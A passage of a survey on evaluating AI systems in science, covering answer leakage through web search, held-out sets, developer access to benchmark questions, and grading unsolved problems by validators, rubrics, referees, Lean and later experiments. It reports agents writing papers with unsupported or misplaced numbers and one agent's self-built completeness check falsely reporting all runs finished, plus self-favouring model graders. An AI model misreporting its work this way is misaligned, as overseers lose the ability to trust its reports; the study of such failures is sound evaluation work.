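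On MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions. Leaving those questions out lowers its score from 87% to about 85%. The largest inflation the paper reports is 4 points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which no suspicious page came up, 20.8%. But the questions without such pages may be harder. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most about 2 points.

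In a check of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so frequent leaks need not mean much inflation if the model already knows most of the answers. The same leaks could raise the score on a hard test enormously. (TheoPhysEval's agents also did about as well without the web, but its solutions were unpublished.)

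Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on those MedQA questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Whether this is cheating is debatable, since a doctor might want an agent to find the study that answers a medical question.

### Defences and their costs

Testers can block sites that host a test, but copies often exist elsewhere. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before a test's release. This lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but the filter depends on dates that some pages lack. Turning off web access stops these leaks but also prevents legitimate research. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, but someone has to assemble it and make sure it contains the information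 the questions require.

Changing the parameter values in a question is easy and makes a memorized answer useless. In *ABench-Physics*, changing the constants in physics problems lowered the accuracy of mid-2025 models by 22.5% on average. Some of that drop could come from harder arithmetic, and a model that has memorized the method can still use it on the changed problem. Changing the values also requires a program that can recompute the answer, so it doesn't suit questions that ask for an explanation or a hypothesis.

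Refreshed tests use material newer than the models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 human-written questions about facts published in the 90 days before the test was built. No agent reached 2% without web search. With web search, agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of difficult web searches, and their BrowseComp rankings did not predict their new rankings well. Harder questions may explain part of the drop. *SciDA* (2025) points out that refreshed tests need a constant supply of good new data. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare.

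Unpublished problems such as TheoPhysEval's take experts a lot of time to write, and they protect less against earlier exposure once testers release them. Keeping problems private extends this protection, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its mostly private set of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

### What a held-out set can detect

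For FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues published 160 questions and kept more than 500 as a *held-out set* to watch for contamination of the published ones. A model that has memorized the published questions should score higher on them than on the held-out ones.

The published and unpublished questions may also differ in quality, because experts chose which ones to publish. One way to account for this is to compare a model trained before publication with one trained afterwards. If the published questions have leaked into training data, the newer model should have a larger gap between its scores on the two groups.

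A small gap between scores on the published questions and scores on the rest would be hard to detect. The research track has 60 published questions and at least 140 others. If a model solves 25% of each group, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the gap would have to be about 13 points to distinguish it from chance.

Comparison with a held-out set also can't detect contamination that raises scores on both sets. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose about equally on the half the model had trained on and the half it hadn't, so comparing the two would have suggested that nothing was wrong. A different test of the same skill might have revealed the problem.

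### When the developer owns the questions

OpenAI created FrontierScience, keeps the held-out questions and tests its own models on them. The held-out questions can help OpenAI notice that published ones have leaked, but they give outsiders no assurance that OpenAI hasn't used the held-out ones itself.

FrontierMath raises a similar issue. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the statements and solutions for all but a 50-question holdout. The economist Paul Romer objects in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to those 50, not the statements. In a statement in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI won't train on the material.

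Access to the test questions isn't evidence of misuse, but a developer with access can inflate its score without training on any of them. Suppose it has 20 equally good versions of a model, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it tests all 20 and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be nearly 6 points too high on average. A fresh held-out set would reveal this, because the released version is unlikely to be as lucky again.

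Withholding only the solutions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers or choose a version by its score. The developer can still see which topics to train on, or pay experts to solve the problems. An outside organization could keep both the problems and the solutions private and run the tests itself. But a model that runs on the developer's own servers has to receive the questions there, so the developer could record them and use them to prepare for later tests.

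## How can answers be judged when nobody knows the correct one?

Unsolved questions have no answer key for a developer to see or a model to memorize, but graders also have nothing to compare a response with. Test makers have instead looked for signs that an answer is wrong, asked experts to read the argument, had a program check a proof, or waited for an experiment to settle the question. Some of the tests below use questions that aren't strictly unsolved, because somebody has the answer but hasn't published it, or published it only after the cutoff date of the models' training data.

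### Ruling out wrong answers

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are about science and technology, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science fiction novel. The team started with about 3 million unanswered questions and used rules about age, views and votes to cut them to 33,916. Language models then dropped questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

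The team calls its model graders *validators*, because their main job is to rule out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. The main version makes three checks in order:

1. A model infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual errors, arithmetic mistakes and faulty logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

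Each check runs three times, and an answer that fails once is out.

To test how well this works, the team needed questions with known answers. It used 500 written-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam as a stand-in and hid the stored answers from the validators. Five models supplied the responses, of which only about 13% were correct. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

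| Validator | Decisions that were right | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 21.6% | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 58.1% | 78.5% | 20.7% |
| o3, three checks | 81.7% | 34.4% | 31.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must accept | 85.4% | 24.6% | 40.0% |

Precision matters most here because experts have to read whatever the validator accepts. The strictest version accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected 49 other correct answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% a validator would have achieved by rejecting every answer.

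Errors in Humanity's Last Exam carry over into these figures. If a stored answer is wrong, a validator that accepts a correct response appears to have made a mistake. A few such cases matter a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose 25 of the 435 responses marked wrong were really correct, and the strictest validator accepted a quarter of them, as it did with other correct responses. Then about 6 of its 24 apparent mistakes were correct decisions, and its precision was about 55% instead of 40%. Conversely, a response that repeats the question writer's mistake is marked correct, so a validator that accepts it looks more precise than it is. A team that picks its validator by these figures may pick one that agrees with a faulty answer key. Nie and colleagues also tried their validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and saw a similar pattern, which is somewhat reassuring.

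The validator accepted at least one model's answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and found that 10 had been answered correctly. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator did not detect.

The 10 out of 91 probably understates the validator's precision, because an answer is easier to prove wrong than right, so wrong answers are overrepresented among the experts' verdicts. The count of solved questions may also be too low. If the validator rejects two thirds of correct answers, as the o3 version did on Humanity's Last Exam, it could have rejected about 20 more correct answers.

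Counting the answers a validator accepts is also a poor way to rank models. On the stand-in questions, four of the five answering models came first under at least one of six validators, and simple validators tended to overrate answers from their own model family. The project's website therefore ranks models only by the questions people have confirmed as solved.

### Conditions set by the scientist

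A scientist who poses a research problem may not know the answer but can often say what a good answer would have to include. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also gave the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions.

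Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, which fall into three groups:

- *Integrity.* The paper honestly describes the work, and its numbers match the records.
- *Completeness.* The agent has handed in everything the task requires, such as code and logs.
- *Sufficiency.* The work meets the scientist's standard for success.

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. The model grader, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 on integrity. Astra itself wrote 11 of the 21 that passed, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. One submission was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard.

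The all-or-nothing rule partly explains the zero. Each submission had to meet about 80 criteria, and an agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about 20% of the time. Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the rest. In addition, 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments, while only 83 missed a scientific target.

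In one of the more serious failures, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished, although four planned experiments had never started.

Most of the integrity failures seem to be careless reporting, although they look like fabrication. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files and found 53 reported results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation presented as an error rate, and only 6 had no source. A program that only searches the files for each number would miss most of these mistakes.

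Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed 6, so the figure of 114 depends partly on the grader. Some of the submissions Astra graded were its own, but the Claude-based grader also ranked OpenAI's agents above the other groups.

Even a paper that met every condition could be wrong. A *necessary condition* is one that every correct answer meets, so failing it rules an answer out, but meeting it doesn't prove an answer correct unless every wrong answer fails it. Suppose nobody knew how fast the falling stone lands. A physicist could require that a formula for the speed have the right units, give zero for a height of zero and increase with height. The formula $\sqrt{gh}$ meets all three conditions and is wrong by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Similarly, an agent might honestly report that its new method beats the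 old one, when the improvement comes from a difference between the experiments that the scientist hadn't thought to exclude.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested how much their rubrics miss by asking the original authors to criticize papers from three of the agents, without telling them which agent wrote which. The team then counted how many of these criticisms the rubrics covered, and how often the model grader agreed:

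| What the scientists were asked about | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The automatic grading thus captured fewer than half of the criticisms of scientific quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new method. The rubric covered this, but the grader gave the paper credit because it listed comparisons with earlier methods. No submission has met all the conditions, so it is still unknown what scientists would think of one that did.

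### Expert review of new proofs

An expert can judge a mathematical proof without knowing the answer in advance, because the proof itself contains the evidence. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from its contributors' research. The contributors have solved these problems but haven't published the solutions. A correct AI proof may take a completely different approach from the contributor's, so referees have to read each one instead of checking whether the two match.

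*First Proof* (2026) describes the first batch, an informal experiment in February with no grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) presents the second as a proper benchmark, in which two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the project paid the graders and brought them to Harvard for two days. Reviewing a typical proof for a journal takes six months or more.

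The graders counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, the standard journals call "accept with minor revisions". Depending on how borderline proofs are counted, the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The best system was built around the same GPT model, which could consult Claude, Gemini and other models when it got stuck.

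The borderline cases are a small part of the uncertainty. With only ten problems, even a count of exactly seven gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 40% to 89%.

The third batch followed in October 2026. According to First Proof (2026), 30 reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the review as double blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a problem counted as solved if the answer scored at least 0.5.

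| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (several models, including GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) | 4 of 10 |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize (Kimi K3, an open-weight model) | 0 of 10 |

The negative scores are meant to discourage wrong proofs, which waste referees' time. A blank answer scores zero. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined five of the problems and solved three of the five it attempted.

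First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This implies earlier scores of seven and five, the upper ends of the reported ranges. The comparison is approximate, and the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Once the human solutions are public, developers can test new systems without assembling referees, but the results are less informative. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which a language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper calls these grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so a system could be graded correct for stating the right theorem even if its proof has a gap.

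### Proofs that a program can check

A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so judging the proof requires neither a reference answer nor a referee. Researchers can therefore test AI on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other systems solved none.

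People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when formalizing it, a system could disprove the formal statement by proving that 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept this disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

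Many new proofs also lack a complete formal version. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release on 372 open problems had a full Lean certificate. Mathematicians have to read the others. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs from the release and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

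### Waiting for the experiment

An experiment can check claims that Lean can't, such as whether a new drug works. A tester can record a model's prediction and grade it when the result comes in, but developers may have replaced the model by then.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues avoided the wait by using finished experiments that were too recent to be in the models' training data. Their 405 questions cover studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question describes the experimental setup and asks for the outcome, as a multiple-choice, written or numerical answer. A numerical answer counts as correct if it falls within a set range. As with other questions based on papers, a reported result may later turn out to be wrong.

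The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 25%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23% and GPT-5.2 scored 21%. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The models date from around the end of 2025, and testing newer ones would require newer experiments.

The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and got about 5% right on questions they judged infeasible and about 80% on those they judged feasible. The models' accuracy hardly changed with their own ratings of confidence and feasibility, and stayed at about 20% even when both were high.

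Knowing which predictions are likely to be right matters more than the overall score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose experts judge 20 of 100 experiments feasible to predict. They predict 16 of those 20 correctly and 4 of the other 80, which is 20% overall. A laboratory could skip or postpone some of the 20 experiments and rely on the experts' predictions, which would usually be right. Now suppose a model predicts 26 of the 100 correctly, but its feasibility ratings are unrelated to its accuracy. Only about 5 of its predictions for the 20 experiments it rated most feasible would be right.

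### Judging whether an idea is new

A proposed research question may have no result to wait for. Evaluators then have to judge the question itself, partly on whether it is new. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) tested whether models can judge novelty.

They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. People checked a sample of 50 and agreed that the papers addressed them. Other models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and proposed five research questions of their own. Model judges scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on how original they were, how well they addressed a gap in earlier work, and how non-obvious they were.

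The judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and preferred them to the authors' questions. This preference was stronger when they saw the questions side by side. Human experts, however, preferred the authors' questions.

The scoring favored the models because it compared the best of their five questions with a single question from the authors. If the scores were random and never tied, the best of five would win 83% of the time, so a high win rate alone is weak evidence that a judge finds the models' questions better. But this advantage doesn't explain why side-by-side comparison strengthened the preference, since both methods used the best of five.

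The experts' main complaint was that many of the models' questions were narrow. Some stayed too close to a single earlier paper or dataset, or asked only for a diagnosis of why some method fails. Such a question can be new only because nobody thought it worth asking. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had the model judges score narrowness explicitly, the results agreed better with the experts' views on which questions were obvious. A better rubric might therefore fix part of the problem, but in this case people first had to notice that the rubric left out narrowness.
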